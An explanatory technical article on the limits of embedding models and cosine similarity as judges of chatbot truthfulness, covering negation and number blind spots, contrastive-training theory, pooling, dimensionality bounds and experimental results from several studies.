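# How the blind spots of embedding models limit their use as judges of other models' truthfulness

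## How an embedding model is used to judge truthfulness

An embedding model (also called a sentence encoder) is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should have vectors that are close together. Developers use this closeness as an inexpensive way to check whether a chatbot's answer matches the document it should be based on, whether several answers to one question agree, or whether a rewritten instruction keeps its original meaning. The check can fail when two texts share nearly all their words but make opposite claims.

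In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) used nine embedding models to compare the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its simple negation and with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". The sentence and its paraphrase come from a collection of pairs that people rated for similarity, and this pair's rating was 0.96 out of 1. The models' similarity scores, which have a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.93 to 0.97 for the negation and from 0.82 to 0.95 for the paraphrase. Eight of the nine models scored the negation as more similar than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie.

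The models do better on most pairs than on this one. Across the collection's close paraphrases, eight of the same models ranked the paraphrase above the negation 77 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. They still got nearly one in four wrong, on a distinction that few human readers would miss.

### From text to vector to cosine

*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a current embedding model from Google. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a network computes a vector for each token that also depends on the tokens around it. The model then averages these vectors into one, converts the result to 768 numbers and rescales it to length 1. A five-word sentence and a five-hundred-word page both become 768 numbers, and those numbers reflect the word "not" only if its effect remains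 after the averaging.

The network learns which texts to place close together through contrastive training. Developers collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. After each batch of pairs, an algorithm adjusts the network so that the vectors of paired texts move closer together and those of other texts move apart. *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (2026) describes the standard two-stage procedure. The first stage uses a very large number of loosely matched pairs. The second uses more carefully labelled pairs and adds "hard negatives", texts that resemble a match without being one. The paper's experiments used batches of 4,096 in the first stage and 512 in the second. The labels record only which texts belong together, not whether they are true.

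To compare two finished vectors, software computes their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

In the cosine formula, the numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the numerator is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. Both vectors have length 1, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so the cosine is 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and vectors at right angles, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a cosine of 0. Stretching a vector without changing its direction does not change the cosine.

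A cosine is meaningful only in comparison with other cosines from the same model, which is a problem for any program that compares it with a fixed threshold. A cosine of 0.9, for example, does not mean that two sentences have 90 percent the same meaning. Cao found that models in the widely used E5 family gave cosines between 0.6 and 1 to pairs of sentences that people had rated as nearly unrelated, between 0 and 0.2. The order of the models' scores still followed the human ratings fairly well.

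### Models that take both texts at once

An embedding model processes each text separately. A cross-encoder takes both texts as a single input and returns a score or a label for the pair. The most important cross-encoder for judging truthfulness is the natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies the first text as entailing the second, contradicting it or being neutral towards it. The cosine similarity between two embeddings has no value reserved for contradiction.

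*Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) compares the running times of the two designs. To find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, a cross-encoder has to process all 49,995,000 possible pairs, which took about 65 hours on a graphics processor of the time. An embedding model processes each sentence once, which took about 5 seconds, and comparing the vectors took a hundredth of a second.

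The loss in accuracy depended on the task and the training data. On a standard similarity benchmark, the two designs scored within about a point of each other when trained only on the benchmark's own sentence pairs. When both were first trained on NLI data as well, the cross-encoder scored about 3 points higher. On arguments about topics absent from the training data, the embedding model's agreement with human ratings was about 7 points lower than the cross-encoder's. Reimers and Gurevych attribute this gap to the cross-encoder being able to compare two sentences word by word, while the embedding model has to place each sentence correctly on its own. Many systems combine the designs. *Cross-Encoders*, a documentation page for the widely used software library SentenceTransformers, suggests fetching the 100 nearest texts with an embedding model and re-ranking them with a cross-encoder.

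A cross-encoder processes two texts together, so it can detect a changed word, but whether its score reflects that change depends on its training labels. A cross-encoder trained to rank search results scores relevance, and a false answer can be fully relevant.

A third option is to use a large language model as a judge. The developer gives it the source, the answer and an instruction in ordinary words, such as to report any claim that the source does not support. It can check the claims one at a time before giving a verdict. But it is the most expensive option, since every verdict takes a call to a large model.

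### Truth, faithfulness and consistency

"Truthfulness" covers at least three properties: factual accuracy, faithfulness to a source, and consistency across repeated answers. A chatbot can have one without the others. Suppose a museum opened in 1912, but a leaflet misprints the year as 1921. A chatbot that answers "1921" from the leaflet is faithful to its source but factually wrong. The correct answer, "1912", would be unfaithful to the leaflet. A chatbot that answers "1921" ten times out of ten is also consistent, as it would be if it had made the year up.

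Researchers define hallucination differently. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) includes both conflict with world knowledge and unfaithfulness to the prompt, while the benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) treats hallucination and factuality as separate. Here, "hallucination" means any output that is false or unsupported by its source, and the text specifies which is meant where the difference matters.

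*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on RAGTruth, a set of model answers in which human annotators had marked every passage that the source contradicts or fails to support. RAGTruth counts a correct statement as a hallucination if the source does not contain it. A detector could therefore do well on this test and still be useless for catching an answer that repeats a misprint in the source.

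Of the three, consistency is the least closely tied to truth. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model repeats, with the same meaning, in all 15 further samples. In the paper's tests on models of up to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up more of a large model's remaining errors, so agreement among its answers is a weaker sign of truth than its overall error rate would suggest.

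### Where the embeddings come in

Cosine similarity compares the embeddings of two texts, so an embedding model can help judge whether a claim about the world is true only by comparing it with a text that a person already trusts. The model's three main uses differ in where that trusted text comes from.

The most direct use compares an answer with its source. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) gives a typical score for systems that answer from retrieved documents, which is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the embedding of the answer and that of any retrieved document. A high score means the answer is far from every retrieved document, so the detector flags it as a probable hallucination. Using this score to judge faithfulness assumes that a source supports the answers close to it.

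Other methods work without a source. The developer asks a model the same question several times and measures how much its answers differ. According to Agnimo and colleagues, these methods commonly compute a similarity for each pair of answers, based on word overlap or meaning, and combine the results into one uncertainty score. The comparison operator, which computes the similarity, may be an embedding model or an NLI model. These methods measure whether the answers are consistent, though their users generally want to know whether they are true.

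Similarity gates are software checks that accept or reject a text by comparing its cosine similarity to another text with a fixed threshold. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) lists several kinds. One grades an answer against a reference answer, which comes close to measuring truth if the reference is right. A drift guard checks that a rewritten instruction still means the same as the original, which is a test of faithfulness. Other gates drop documents as redundant or decide whether to reuse a stored answer, and these assume that similar texts are interchangeable.

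*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) includes an example in which an embedding model compared a language model's response, the reference answer and a negated copy of the reference. The reference and its negation had the second-highest cosine similarity, after the reference and the response. This is a single example, but a grader with a threshold slightly below the negation's score would have marked the negation correct.

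Engineers have good reasons to use an embedding model despite its drawbacks. A company that rents a language model through another firm's programming interface sees only the text that goes in and comes out, not the internal states that some of the stronger detectors need. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, adds that sampling each question again, typically 5 to 20 times, is impractical at scale, and treats a single pass over the question and answer as the realistic setting. An embedding model fits these limits because it needs only text and can be small. The text-only version of EmbeddingGemma 2 has 271 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of a typical chatbot.

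How much compute an embedding model saves over an NLI model depends on the number of comparisons. To compare one answer with one short source, an NLI model needs one pass and an embedding model needs two, so compute is little reason to choose the embedding model. Comparing ten sampled answers with each other involves 45 pairs, so an NLI model needs at least 45 passes, while an embedding model needs ten. If a system already searches its documents by embedding, it has stored their vectors and only needs to embed the answer.

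### Measuring wording and measuring error

To find out whether a score depends on meaning or only on wording, a researcher has to measure the wording separately. A common measure of word overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" share six of seven words, which gives 0.86. "France has Paris as its capital" makes the same claim as the first sentence but shares only three of nine words with it, which gives 0.33. In the test material that Frias built, the average overlap with the original was about 0.72 for instructions with their meaning reversed and about 0.06 for faithful full rewrites, so a score based on wording alone would rate the reversed instructions as closer to the original.

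Three more measures describe how well a detector performs. The invented examples below use the earlier score, 1 minus the highest cosine similarity with the source, so a hallucination should score high.

| Answer | Status | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: invents an unrelated event | hallucination | 0.40 |
| B: adds an unsupported detail | hallucination | 0.25 |
| C: copies the source but changes a number | hallucination | 0.10 |
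| D: restates the source in fresh words | sound | 0.30 |
| E: summarises the source | sound | 0.15 |
| F: shortens one sentence | sound | 0.12 |
| G: quotes the source | sound | 0.05 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen sound answer. The three hallucinations and four sound answers in the table make 12 pairings. Hallucination A outscores all four sound answers, B outscores three and C outscores one, so the AUROC is 8/12, or 0.67. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that sound answers tend to score higher than hallucinations. If C were the only hallucination, for example, the AUROC would be 1/4, or 0.25.

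Tan and colleagues observed such a collapse when they tested semantic entropy, which measures how far sampled answers spread over different meanings, on an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to science questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. A better way of comparing answers would not have helped with the self-consistent errors, because those answers did agree.

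AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold, but a detector in use needs one. If it flags every answer that scores 0.20 or more, it catches A and B and wrongly flags D. Its coverage, the share of hallucinations it flags, is two out of three (67 percent), and its false positive rate, the share of sound answers it flags, is one out of four (25 percent). Lowering the threshold to 0.10 also catches C, but it flags three of the four sound answers.

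Coverage means little without the false positive rate, because a detector that flags everything has full coverage. When Sinha used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge false answers written by ChatGPT, it reached 67 percent coverage, missing a third of the hallucinations, with a false positive rate of 7 percent. Sinha estimated a false positive rate of about 78 percent at the same coverage for a detector that averaged embedding, NLI and token-matching scores.

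## Why training for similarity need not record truth

Contrastive training works by making one quantity, the loss, as small as possible. If the loss does not depend on whether a text is true, training gives the model no direct reason to place true and false texts apart. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, analyse a widely used form of the contrastive loss. For a text y, its partner x and M other texts x₁ to x_M, known as negatives, the loss is

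−log [ exp(f(x)·f(y)/τ) / ( exp(f(x)·f(y)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(f(xᵢ)·f(y)/τ) ) ]

Here f(x) is the vector for x, rescaled to length 1, so f(x)·f(y) is the cosine similarity of x and y. The temperature τ is a positive constant that controls how much a difference in cosine similarity affects the loss. If τ = 0.1 and the similarity is 0.8 for the partner and 0.6 for a single negative, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the negative's similarity is 0.2 instead, the loss falls to about 0.002.

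Wang and Isola prove that as the number of negatives grows, the average loss minus log M approaches the sum of two terms, where E stands for an average:

- alignment: −(1/τ) E[f(x)·f(y)], over paired texts x and y
- uniformity: E[log E exp(f(x)·f(x′)/τ)], over texts x and x′ drawn independently

The alignment term is smallest when the two texts in every pair have the same vector. The uniformity term is smallest when the vectors of all texts are spread evenly over the sphere, if some encoder can spread them that way.

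Both terms of the loss depend only on which texts form pairs and how often each text occurs. If Australia moved its capital from Canberra to Sydney, many sentences in the training data would become false, but the loss would not change.

This shows only that training need not record truth, not that it cannot. The uniformity term pushes all texts apart, including a sentence and its negation. But the texts being compared in training are mostly unrelated, so a model can separate them by topic alone. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti et al., 2026) makes this point about CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in a shared space. Even a very large batch rarely contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass", so a model that responds only to the content words can still reach a low loss.

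The choice of training pairs can also add information that the formula lacks. If most of the passages that developers pair with questions are correct, for example, the model may learn to place "Canberra" closer than "Sydney" to a question about Australia's capital. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) applies this idea to negation, using training data that treats "I will probably go to school" as a match for "I will go to school" and "I will not go to school" as a negative. Such pairs teach a model that the two claims differ but not which one is true, which is enough for a judge that compares an answer with a trusted text.

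Language models are trained to predict text, which can reward recording truth more directly than training for similarity does. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) studies a deliberately small network trained on artificial statements. The network first memorised facts, then more slowly developed a direction in its internal vectors that separated true statements from false ones. The direction developed only when neighbouring clauses tended to be true together or false together, so that the truth of one helped to predict the next. Many embedding models start out as language models and might inherit such a direction, but nothing in the alignment or uniformity term would preserve it.

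### Marín's three types of hallucination

Marín uses the alignment term to predict which hallucinations an embedding model can reveal. He measures the angle between vectors and defines a "plausibility region" for each question, which contains the vectors of on-topic answers, meaning those that share vocabulary, names and sentence form with well-founded answers. He then distinguishes three types of hallucination.

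A Type I unfaithful answer stays near the question and ignores the source. Alignment should draw an answer towards a source whose content it uses, so Marín divides the answer's angle from the question by its angle from the source. An answer 60 degrees from the question and 40 from the source scores 1.5, while one 30 degrees from the question and 60 from the source scores 0.5. He predicts that Type I answers score below 1. The ratio is not designed for answers that drift away from both texts.

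In **Type II**, the answer lies outside the plausibility region, as with an invented institution or a made-up mechanism. Subtracting the question's vector from the answer's gives an arrow from the question to the answer. Marín averages the arrows of many verified question-answer pairs and predicts that the arrow of an invented answer will point away from this average. The prediction depends on the verified pairs' arrows having a common direction.

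**A Type III answer lies inside the region but is false.** This is a within-frame error, such as answering "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital. Sydney and Canberra are both well-known Australian names and fit the same sentence, so Marín predicts that angles between questions and answers cannot separate the false answer from the correct one.

Marín calls the Type III prediction a working hypothesis and says it has not yet been formally proved for arbitrary contrastive encoders. His tests on particular encoders can support the hypothesis but cannot prove it in general. He nevertheless concludes, more categorically, that such a detector "cannot, in principle, catch within-frame factual errors".

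The argument has a gap, because two answers in the same region can still be at different points, and a small but consistent difference in angle would be enough to rank them. The prediction also cannot hold for every contrastive encoder. A developer could pair the question with "Canberra" and use "Sydney" as a hard negative, and training would then push the two answers apart. A valid theorem would have to restrict the training pairs, for example to pairs that contain no information about which of two similar answers is correct.

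### How averaging hides a changed word

The way a model builds its sentence vector can also make a minimal edit hard to detect. According to *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025), the most common method is mean pooling, which averages the token vectors.

Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens whose vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. An editor replaces one token with another whose vector is at right angles to all the rest. The two sentences still share 19 token vectors, so the dot product of their sums is 19. Each sum has length √20. Dividing the sums by 20 to get averages does not change the angle between them, so

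cosine = 19 / (√20 × √20) = 19/20 = 0.95

The result is the same whether the edit changes "rose" to "fell" or "Monday" to "Tuesday". Inserting "not" without removing anything gives 20/√(20 × 21), or about 0.98. A 20-word paraphrase that keeps only five of the original words scores 0.25.

In real encoders, unlike in this example, each token's vector depends on the surrounding words, so changing one word can alter the vectors of the other 19. Suppose each of those 19 new vectors has a cosine of 0.8 with the old one. If they all turn in unrelated directions, the sentence cosine drops to 19 × 0.8/20 = 0.76. If they all turn towards one shared direction, it drops to about 0.28. A network that marked every token as negated could therefore produce a very different sentence vector even after averaging. The high cosines between the polar bear sentence and its negation suggest that the models Cao tested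 shift their token vectors very little in this shared way. Real token vectors also tend to point in broadly similar directions, which raises all the cosines.

Encoders that do not average token vectors show the same failure. Three of Cao's nine models belong to the BGE family, which uses the vector of a single summary token. They gave the polar bear negation cosines of 0.94 to 0.96 and the paraphrase only 0.88 to 0.89. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Under a simplifying approximation, the summary token's vector is a weighted average of the other tokens' vectors, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1.

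### Information that cosine barely uses

A sentence and its negation can have a high cosine even when their vectors contain the information needed to tell them apart. Suppose 96 percent of each vector's squared length comes from the sentence's topic and 4 percent from its polarity, meaning whether it affirms or denies the claim. The two vectors would then have the same topic part and opposite polarity parts, giving a cosine of 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92. A classifier that used only the polarity part would separate them every time.

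Researchers test for such information with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a weight for each entry of the vector. Sammani and colleagues had a language model negate 4,000 image captions, then trained a probe to distinguish the originals from the negated versions. The probe was at least 99 percent accurate on vectors from an intermediate layer of CLIP's text encoder, for all three versions of CLIP. But a probe can succeed by detecting words such as "no", even if the vector doesn't record what the caption denies. The signal was also clearest in the intermediate layers, whereas a similarity judge uses only the final vector.

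*Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used CLIP's final vectors to rank photographs by their similarity to the queries "a X" and "no X", where X was an object such as a dog. The two rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94. The "no X" ranking should have placed photographs without the object above those with it, but its AUROC was only about 0.11, which means it was close to the reverse of the correct order.

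The text vectors did contain a usable signal of negation. Subtracting the vector of "X" from that of "not X" gave similar directions for different objects, with an average cosine of 0.62. Ranking photographs along these directions put those without the object first with an AUROC of 0.70. Alshehri and colleagues also split each query's vector into a part that the object's name accounted for and a remainder. Amplifying the remainder raised the AUROC for negated queries from 0.12 to about 0.66. This failed for "neither A nor B", because the remainder gave higher scores to photographs that contained the objects.

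The general mechanism also applies to text-only models, because a cosine adds up contributions from every part of the vector and a large topic component can outweigh a small polarity component. The numbers do not carry over, because a photograph contains no "not" and its vector may have nothing to match the negation in a caption. Two texts can both contain a negation, so comparing them is easier in principle. The cosines of some text encoders do reflect polarity. The two strongest of the nine configurations that Frias tested separated reversals from paraphrases with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90 when word overlap was equal.

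Direct evidence from text-only models concerns sentiment, a related property. Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, tested eleven encoders on sentences from film reviews. A linear probe on the strongest model for this task distinguished positive from negative reviews with 91.3 percent accuracy. When the same model's cosine similarities were used to rank sentences with the same sentiment first, average precision was 64.3 out of 100, compared with about 50 for a random order. In four of the encoders, the direction separating positive from negative reviews accounted for only 2.4 to 6.7 percent of the total variation among vectors.

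Moghadasi also reports that pairs with the same sentiment had an average cosine only 0.003 to 0.064 higher than pairs with opposite sentiments. This gap is less informative than the ranking result, because the gap for news topics was also only 0.02 to 0.08 in the three encoders tested, even though these models capture topic similarity well.

Cao's results suggest that text embeddings also contain information about negation. Cao kept each model's vectors and used 1,000 training examples to learn how much weight to give each entry. This raised the average accuracy of eight models from 59 to 75 percent on a harder test that combined negations with antonyms, where guessing would give 33 percent. Rescaling entries cannot add information about a sentence, so the vectors must already have contained some of the information the test required.

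Numbers are a different case, because simple reweighting of embeddings recovers little numerical information. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested whether 24 models place "2 meters" closer to "2.5 meters" than to "7 meters", and made similar comparisons for mass, volume and time. Cosine similarity ordered 66.9 percent of the test comparisons correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A linear probe that could reweight the differences between vectors got only 68.4 percent right, though a more flexible classifier might find more. Moghadasi found clearer evidence of missing information for hate speech, where a probe on one recent encoder did slightly worse than always choosing the most common label.

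### What the limit on dimensions proves

A vector with a fixed number of entries can represent only so much, and Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a limit of this kind. Their theorem concerns search. Suppose a collection has n documents, and for every possible set of k documents there must be a query that ranks exactly those k first. The lowest-scoring document in the set must also beat every document outside it by at least 2γ, where γ is a fixed margin. The number of dimensions d must then satisfy

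d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. The proof shows that queries for different sets must be at least 2γ apart, and that only a limited number of such points fit on a sphere in d dimensions. With 100 documents, sets of two and γ = 0.1, there are 4,950 possible sets and the bound is four dimensions. With a million documents and sets of 1,000, it is 3,296, more than many models have.

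Weller and colleagues' bound matters most when the required sets are large. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) shows that the dimensions needed for the best possible embeddings grow only logarithmically with the amount of data. This is compatible with the bound, which also grows roughly logarithmically with n when k is fixed.

Real models can fail well before they reach the limit. Weller and colleagues built a test with 46 short documents about people's likes and simple questions such as "Who likes Quokkas?". Vectors adjusted directly to the answers solved it with 12 dimensions, but embedding models with up to 4,096 dimensions could not, even when allowed to return 20 documents per question. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy* (2026) also distinguishes what vectors can represent from what a trained encoder learns.

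The theorem shows that a model with too few dimensions must fail on some sets of documents, but Weller and colleagues cannot say in advance which ones. It therefore does not settle whether embeddings can separate true claims from false ones. Separating a claim from its negation can take just one dimension. A 768-dimensional model could use 767 entries for the topic and one for polarity, positive for an affirmed claim and negative for a denied one. The theorem does not rule this out, so the limit on dimensions cannot explain why a model misses a "not".

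### Why a later hyperbolic projection changes nothing

Changing the geometry after training does not help either. Hyperbolic space is a curved space in which distances grow rapidly towards the edge, and models trained in it can represent hierarchies well. Frias examined a software pipeline that took finished embeddings of length 1, projected them into a ball that represents hyperbolic space, and ranked texts by distance there. The projection multiplies a vector v by tanh(√c‖v‖)/(√c‖v‖), where c > 0 sets the curvature. Since every v has length 1, this factor is the same for all of them, and every point lands at the same distance from the centre. The hyperbolic distance between two projected vectors u and v is then

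d = (1/√c) arcosh(1 + ½ sinh²(2√c) ‖u − v‖²)

This distance increases whenever ‖u − v‖ increases. For vectors of length 1, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v), so a higher cosine always means a smaller hyperbolic distance. Projection therefore leaves the ranking of texts by cosine unchanged. One of the models Cao tested gave the polar bear negation a cosine of 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82. With c = 1, these become distances of 1.19 and 1.88, so the negation is still closer. The proof does not apply to models trained in hyperbolic space from the start, because their points can lie at different distances from the centre.

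## Tests that change one word, name or number

The theory doesn't establish how badly real models handle a changed word, so researchers have measured it. They take a sentence, make a minimal edit (a change of one or a few words that alters what the sentence claims) and compute the cosine similarity of the two versions. A cosine means little on its own, so each experiment needs a baseline, such as a paraphrase, a harmless edit or a pair of unrelated sentences. The choice of baseline limits what the experiment can show.

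### Early tests of negation

Blagec, Xu and colleagues trained several kinds of sentence encoder on 1.7 million research articles in *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021, first published in 2019). The best single model's scores correlated at 0.82 with experts' ratings of 100 sentence pairs. Word overlap alone, measured by the Jaccard index, reached 0.75, so a model could do fairly well on these pairs by responding mainly to wording.

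The researchers then built 13 sentence pairs by hand that contradicted each other through a negation, and 7 that did so through an antonym. All six models gave both kinds of contradiction a higher average cosine similarity than they gave 11 pairs that experts had rated as highly similar. The model with the best benchmark result averaged 0.93 for negations, 0.97 for antonyms and 0.65 for the similar pairs. Another model's averages were nearly equal, at 0.98, 0.99 and 0.97.

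Blagec and colleagues did not test for statistical significance because they had so few pairs, and the models they tested belong to an earlier generation. The contradictory pairs probably shared more words than the similar ones, which could explain much of the difference.

Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, ran a larger test with a control. They took 1,000 Reddit comments and made six variants of each. Four replace one word with a synonym, an antonym, a misspelling or a random word that fits the gap. The other two add or remove "not", either at the main verb or at the word the antonym replaces. For a comment that ends in "illegal", the synonym is "illegitimate", the antonym is "legal" and one negation is "not illegal". The synonym is the control because it changes a word but keeps the claim. If a model's scores reflect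 meaning, the synonym should score higher than the negation.

To compare 60 models with different ranges of cosines, Chiang and colleagues normalised each score:

normalised similarity = (cos − cos_avg) / (1 − cos_avg)

Here cos_avg is the model's average cosine for 250,000 random pairs of comments. Suppose that average is 0.7, and a comment and its negation have a cosine of 0.94. The normalised similarity is then (0.94 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7), or 0.8. If random pairs average 0.1 instead, the same cosine gives (0.94 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or about 0.93.

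The training data influenced the results most. Models trained only on questions and their answers gave a sentence and its negation a high similarity score. Chiang and colleagues suggest that this is reasonable, since a sentence may be a valid answer to a question whether or not it contains a negation. Models trained on paraphrase data gave negations and antonyms much lower scores. That data included NLI pairs, in which a sentence and its negation count as a contradiction, so training pushed their vectors apart.

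Adding other kinds of data removed this benefit. Some models had trained on 1.17 billion pairs from 32 datasets, of which about 2.8 million (0.24 percent) were NLI pairs. Most of these models scored the negation higher than the synonym. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model handles negation just because its training data contained some contradictions.

Standard similarity benchmarks don't reveal the problem either. Two models had almost identical average benchmark scores, 81.07 and 81.12, but only the first rated sentences and their negations as very similar. The sentences in benchmark pairs usually differ in many words, so a benchmark score is weak evidence of how a model handles a minimal edit.

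Chiang and colleagues deliberately gave HEROS no correct similarity scores to measure the models against. They point out that a sentence and its negation count as different for someone looking for paraphrases, but may count as similar in a search. A doctor who searches for evidence that a drug raises blood pressure will also want the studies that found no such effect. A high score for a negation is correct if similarity means a shared topic, but wrong if a developer treats the score as a sign that two texts agree.

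### Negation in general-purpose models

Later embedding models are trained on larger and more varied data so that one model can serve many tasks. To test how such models handle negation, Cao sorted pairs of sentences into five groups by human ratings of their similarity. A program then negated the first sentence of each pair by adding or removing a "not" at the verb. Cao checked whether the embedding of the original first sentence was closer to that of its negation or that of the other sentence in the pair.

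When people had rated the partner as nearly unrelated, between 0 and 0.2, the negation was closer than the partner in 99 percent of cases, as expected, since a negation keeps the topic. When the partner was a close paraphrase, rated above 0.8, it was usually closer than the negation. For partners rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer in 52 percent of cases, so the models score a negation about as high as a loose paraphrase. On the rating scale, 0.6 means "roughly equivalent, but some important information differs".

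Nobody rated the negated sentences, so the experiment cannot show that the models' scores differ from the ratings people would give. Cao notes that the rating scale is mainly about topic, so people might also have rated some negations near 0.6. The result is still a problem for a judge with a fixed threshold, because a threshold low enough to accept loose paraphrases will also accept many negations.

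In SemAntoNeg, Cao's harder test of negations combined with antonyms, a model has to pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates. For "The soup is hot", for instance, "The soup is not cold" would be correct, while "The soup is cold" and "The soup is not hot" would be wrong. The negation and the antonym in the correct candidate cancel out, so counting changed words does not help.

Without Cao's reweighting, two older encoders scored 31 and 35 percent, about the same as guessing, and eight general-purpose models scored between 47 and 69 percent. Three embedding models built on large language models scored 82, 59 and 55 percent. The best two of these three both use language models with about 7 billion parameters, so size alone does not explain the difference.

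Even 82 percent may overstate how well a model would do as a judge, because SemAntoNeg requires only that the correct candidate score higher than two wrong ones. A judge usually must accept or reject a single answer without seeing the alternatives.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SONAR, a multilingual embedding model. A 44-word sentence about university grants begins by stating that additional funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. Changing it to "may not be available" gave a higher similarity, 0.98, although the negation changes the meaning considerably.

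This test uses only one sentence, and the harmless edit adds two words while the negation adds one. In the simplified averaging example from earlier, adding one word to a 44-word sentence gives a cosine of √(44/45), or about 0.99, and adding two gives √(44/46), or about 0.98. The negation would therefore score higher even if the model treated "not" like any other word. A harmless one-word edit would be a fairer control.

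### Negation inside longer documents

Judges often compare an answer with a whole document, where a single false sentence may be only a small part of the text. Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Coverage Under Contradiction* with 63,372 pairs of documents. They began with collections in which each document supports certain short claims. A language model wrote the opposite of each claim, found the passage that supported the original and rewrote it to support the opposite. In one document, the model changed a statement that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" to one that it "often remains elevated", and left the rest of the document unchanged.

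The researchers then searched the collections with two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a small model from Jina AI. For comparison, they also used BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that scores a document by how often it contains the words of the query and gives rare words more weight. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the original document scored higher than the edited one.

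| Share of the document's characters changed | BM25 | Qwen3 | Jina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 percent | 83.9 | 58.1 | 56.3 |
| Over 25 percent | 61.4 | 60.5 | 55.2 |
| All pairs | 68.8 | 56.0 | 52.2 |

Abrishamchian and colleagues conclude that BM25 separates the two versions much better than the embedding models do. But BM25 cannot detect contradictions. It may score the original higher because the edit removed a word in the query or made the document longer. The percentages also come from somewhat different sets of pairs, since the researchers could compare two scores only when a search had returned both documents in its top 1,000.

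The queries also describe topics without asserting a particular finding. A document that reports a lasting rise in white blood cells is as relevant to a query about blood counts as one that reports a return to normal. A search engine that ranks them equally may be working correctly, so a result near 50 percent is not in itself a failure.

The size of the difference between the two scores matters more for a judge. In the pairs with the smallest edits, the median difference was 0.01 for Qwen3 and rounded to zero for Jina. A threshold could separate a typical pair only if it fell between the two scores. However, these are scores against a topic, and a query that stated the disputed claim might produce a larger difference.

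Some of the edits were also imperfect. Two people checked 120 pairs, half of which an automatic check had marked as doubtful or failed. One judged that the new claim contradicted the old one in 90 percent of cases, and the other in 78 percent. They disagreed more about whether the edited document had stopped supporting the original claim. One said it had in 88 percent of cases, and the other in 58 percent. If a document still supports the original claim elsewhere, its score should barely change.

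### Changed numbers

Numbers need a different kind of test, because changing one can make a small or a large difference to a claim. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduces EmbedNum-1K, a set of 1,000 financial questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer that differ only in a number. One question asks which stocks have a price-to-earnings ratio above 200. The correct answer gives a stock's ratio as 220 and the incorrect one as 180. A model passes if the question's vector has a higher cosine similarity with the correct answer's vector than with the incorrect one's.

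The questions came from a collection of 4,966 about financial databases, each paired with a database query. Deng and colleagues kept the 545 whose query contained a "greater than" or "less than" sign, exactly one number, and no dates. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote a reversed version of each question, such as one asking for ratios below 200 instead of above 200. The researchers selected 1,000 questions, divided evenly between "above" and "below", and had the same model write the answers.

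All numbers in the original set are integers from 1 to 999. The researchers made 17 more versions with numbers in other formats. They tested 13 embedding models: five older encoders, six built on large language models and two commercial models.

Accuracy averaged 54 percent across all models and formats, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The six models built on language models averaged 56 percent and the older encoders 51 percent. The format of the numbers also had a large effect, as these selected average scores show.

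| Number format | Example | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 1 to 999 | 235 | 51.9 |
| One digit | 8 | 55.9 |
| Four digits | 3035 | 50.0 |
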